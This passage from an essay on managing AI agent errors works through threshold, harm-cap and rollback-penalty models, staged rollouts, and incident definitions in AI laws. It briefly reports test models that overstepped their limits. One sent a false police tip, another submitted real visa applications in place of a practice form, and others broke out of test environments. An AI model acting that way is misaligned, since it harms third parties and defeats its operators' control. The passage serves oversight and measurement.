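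Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. In the system described in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), 67 automatic checks had been running blank commands for months, so they could not have found any faults. The remedy was to introduce faults on purpose and see whether the checks caught them. An owner who relies on a cap could do the same with harmless test errors. If the monitoring finds only half of them, the real total may be about twice the recorded one.

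### A threshold fixed in advance

An owner can avoid much of this counting by keeping the threshold for action fixed when errors become less harmful. In the threshold model, the actor who bears a quarter of the harm would then still act only when the chance of being wrong is at most 10%. When the harm per error falls from 36 to 16, total harm drops from 180 to 80, and the combined result rises from −85 to 15, which is better than the result with the cap. For the actor who bears all the harm, a fixed threshold is worse than the cap because less useful work gets done. When the harm per error falls from 9 to 4, this actor's result is 75 with a fixed threshold and 93.75 with the cap.

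The owner should set the rule before introducing rollback or a sandbox, because afterwards people will have got used to the extra freedom and there may be no record of how things were before. The owner should also specify who can change the rule and require evidence that total harm has fallen. A low injury rate or a month without complaints isn't enough. When the RCMP relaxed its Taser rule, its watchdog could find no evidence supporting the change.

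A fixed threshold doesn't limit the number of cases, which is probably why Canadian Taser discharges could rise again under an unchanged rule. If the actor who bears a quarter of the harm gets 4,000 cases a month instead of 1,000, a 10% threshold allows 20 errors, and total harm is 320 units. A cap of 180 would make the actor lower its threshold to 7.5%. The combined result would be 108.75, compared with 60 under the fixed threshold. An owner who expects to give an agent much more work should therefore use both a threshold and a cap.

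The threshold can also change even if nobody changes the setting. Suppose an agent may act when it reports at least 90% confidence, and its reports are accurate. The developer then releases a new model that reports 90% confidence when it is right only 80% of the time. The real threshold for acting has doubled from a 10% to a 20% chance of error, which quadruples the errors in the threshold model. Owners need to check the agent's confidence against actual results after every update. This is difficult when, as Bhatia and Neuman argue, nobody can directly observe what the user wanted.

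### A lasting cost for each rollback

Bhatia and Neuman suggest making rollback less attractive as a substitute for good judgement. Whenever an agent's mistake triggered an automatic remedy, the agent that started the failure would get a permanent mark on its reputation, even if the remedy worked perfectly. Part of the penalty would also fall on whoever gave the agent its authority. They compare this with aviation, where safety programmes record near misses even though nobody was hurt.

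In the threshold model, the mark acts as a penalty added to the harm that the actor expects from an error. At 16 units of harm per error, an actor who bears a quarter of the harm counts only 4. A penalty of 5 units would raise this to 9 and keep the threshold at 10%. A penalty of 12 would raise it to 16, as if the actor bore all the harm. The table compares the remedies after the harm per error falls from 36 to 16. It treats the penalty as a transfer, so someone else gains whatever the actor loses.

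| | Threshold | Errors | Total harm | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 5 | 180 | −85 |
| No remedy | 20% | 20 | 320 | −140 |
| Total harm capped at 180 | 15% | 11.25 | 180 | −41.25 |
| Threshold fixed at 10% | 10% | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Penalty of 12 per error | 5.9% | 1.7 | 28 | 29 |

The penalty does best here only because we assumed that someone knows the right amount and can charge it for every error. It resembles strict liability, except that victims don't have to notice the harm and sue. The developer can ignore a reputation score unless it affects something the developer cares about, such as how much work the agent gets. The score also has to stay with the agent if the developer releases it again under a new name.

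The most serious objection is that the penalty applies to rollbacks, which are the desirable response to an error. Suppose an error does 10 units of harm if left alone, and the developer bears 2.5 of them. Undoing the error leaves only 1 unit of harm, all borne by the developer, so the developer undoes it. A penalty of 2 raises the developer's loss from undoing it to 3, which is more than 2.5. The developer now prefers to leave the error alone, and total harm is 10 units instead of 1.

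A larger penalty for errors that someone else discovers would help. If the developer pays 10 units for each such error, leaving an error alone costs 2.5 units plus 10 times the chance of discovery. Undoing it is then the better choice if that chance is above 5%.

Penalties can also make people less willing to report what went wrong. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report on an AI failure may be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. This risk also weakens the comparison with aviation, where reporting programmes often protect pilots who admit a mistake from punishment. Thurgood likewise says the error budget policy is not meant to punish anyone.

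The penalty could also discourage useful practice. An agent that tries risky methods in a sandbox should trigger many rollbacks, and an agent given the hardest jobs will trigger more than an agent that corrects spelling. Bhatia and Neuman have not tested the proposal. A sensible version would probably exempt sandboxes, compare agents that do similar work, and penalize mistakes much less when an agent reports them itself.

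### Measuring the change

All these remedies work better if the owner knows how total harm has changed. Agents' logs usually show how many actions they took and how many someone reversed. But the number of reversals is a poor estimate of the number of errors, because people miss some errors and sometimes reverse actions that were right. Having people check a random sample of actions gives a better estimate.

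The owner also has to count the harm that errors do to other people. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests that organisations set budgets for money, the risk of failure, and the human attention that goes into work such as reviewing, debugging and approving when they give agents freedom. These budgets mostly cover the organisation itself, so the owner would have to add, for example, the two hours a customer spends correcting a wrong invoice.

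Finally, the owner needs to know what each action replaced, because an agent that takes over a task from a careless clerk may reduce total harm even if it makes many mistakes.

A staged rollout could work like this:

1. Record actions, errors, reversals and other people's losses for a few months before changing anything.
2. Choose at random which teams get the safety measure first. Use whole teams, because people copy their colleagues' habits. In the City of London trial, even officers without Tasers used more force when they worked alongside someone who had one.
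3. Change one thing at a time. Add rollback under the old permissions, and loosen the permissions later. Chicago's police got new Tasers and new training together, so nobody could tell which of them reduced Taser use.
4. Compare the change in total harm per team with the change among teams that are still waiting.
5. Wait for late discoveries before extending the rollout.

An AI's mistakes may take months to discover. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but it found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. A four-week trial could have ended before anyone knew about mistakes like these. Software teams often try a new version on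 a few users first. This catches obvious faults quickly, but the trial may end before people start to use the agent more.

The rollout should stop if total harm rises more, or falls less, than in the comparison group. An owner could easily miss this, as invented figures show.

| | Waiting teams, before | Waiting teams, after | Rollout teams, before | Rollout teams, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
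| Errors | 100 | 110 | 100 | 300 |
| Harm per error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

In the rollout teams, the share of actions that were errors fell from 5% to 3.75%, and harm per action fell by 70%. But total harm rose by 200 units, compared with 100 in the waiting teams, so the rollout seems to have added about 100. The owner should stop the rollout unless the new actions replaced something more harmful. If they replaced manual work that did 150 units of harm, and the table left that out, the rollout reduced total harm by about 50 units.

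A single disaster of a kind the safety measure was supposed to prevent should also stop the rollout at once, because it means the estimate of harm per error was probably wrong. If the results are unclear, the owner can keep the rollout at its current size and collect more data. Rare disasters will remain hard to rule out. After 1,000 errors without a serious loss, the true rate of such losses could still plausibly be 3 in 1,000 errors. If each one does 1,000 units of harm, they could add 3 units to the average harm per error.

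### What AI laws count

Recent AI laws mostly address harm one incident at a time. *California SB 53* (2025), which applies to developers of the most advanced models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". A thousand separate incidents that each destroyed $2 million of property would do $2 billion of damage without meeting this definition.

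The same definition determines what large developers must put in their safety frameworks, which the law describes as procedures for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could follow its framework exactly while the total harm from small errors kept rising. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control that injures someone. From 2027, a state office will publish combined figures each year for these incidents only. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that laws in New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and that none of the recent cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met it.

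The European Union's AI Act also requires reports only for serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that a disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible to count. If an AI system cut off a town's electricity for an hour every week, the outages would not qualify under that heading, however long they continued. The draft does consider scale for fundamental rights, and one of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. It also quotes a broader definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that allows a "series of events" to count as one incident. That wording would make it easier to add up small harms. Many of the Act's main rules for high-risk systems now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been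 published*.

American federal guidance from October 2026 comes closer to counting errors. Hoefer explains that it covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near misses. But the guidance is voluntary, and it leaves out ordinary mistakes that an agent makes within its permissions, such as deleting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit.

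Regulators have good reason not to demand a report on every small error. The Commission's draft warns that authorities would receive a flow of reports that require no action. Regulators could ask for totals instead, much as Utah requires monthly figures from the company behind its acne pilot. A developer might report each quarter how many actions its agents took, how many errors a random check found, and roughly how much time and money other people lost because of those errors. Regulators would have to repeat some of the checks themselves, since a company that checks less carefully will find fewer errors.
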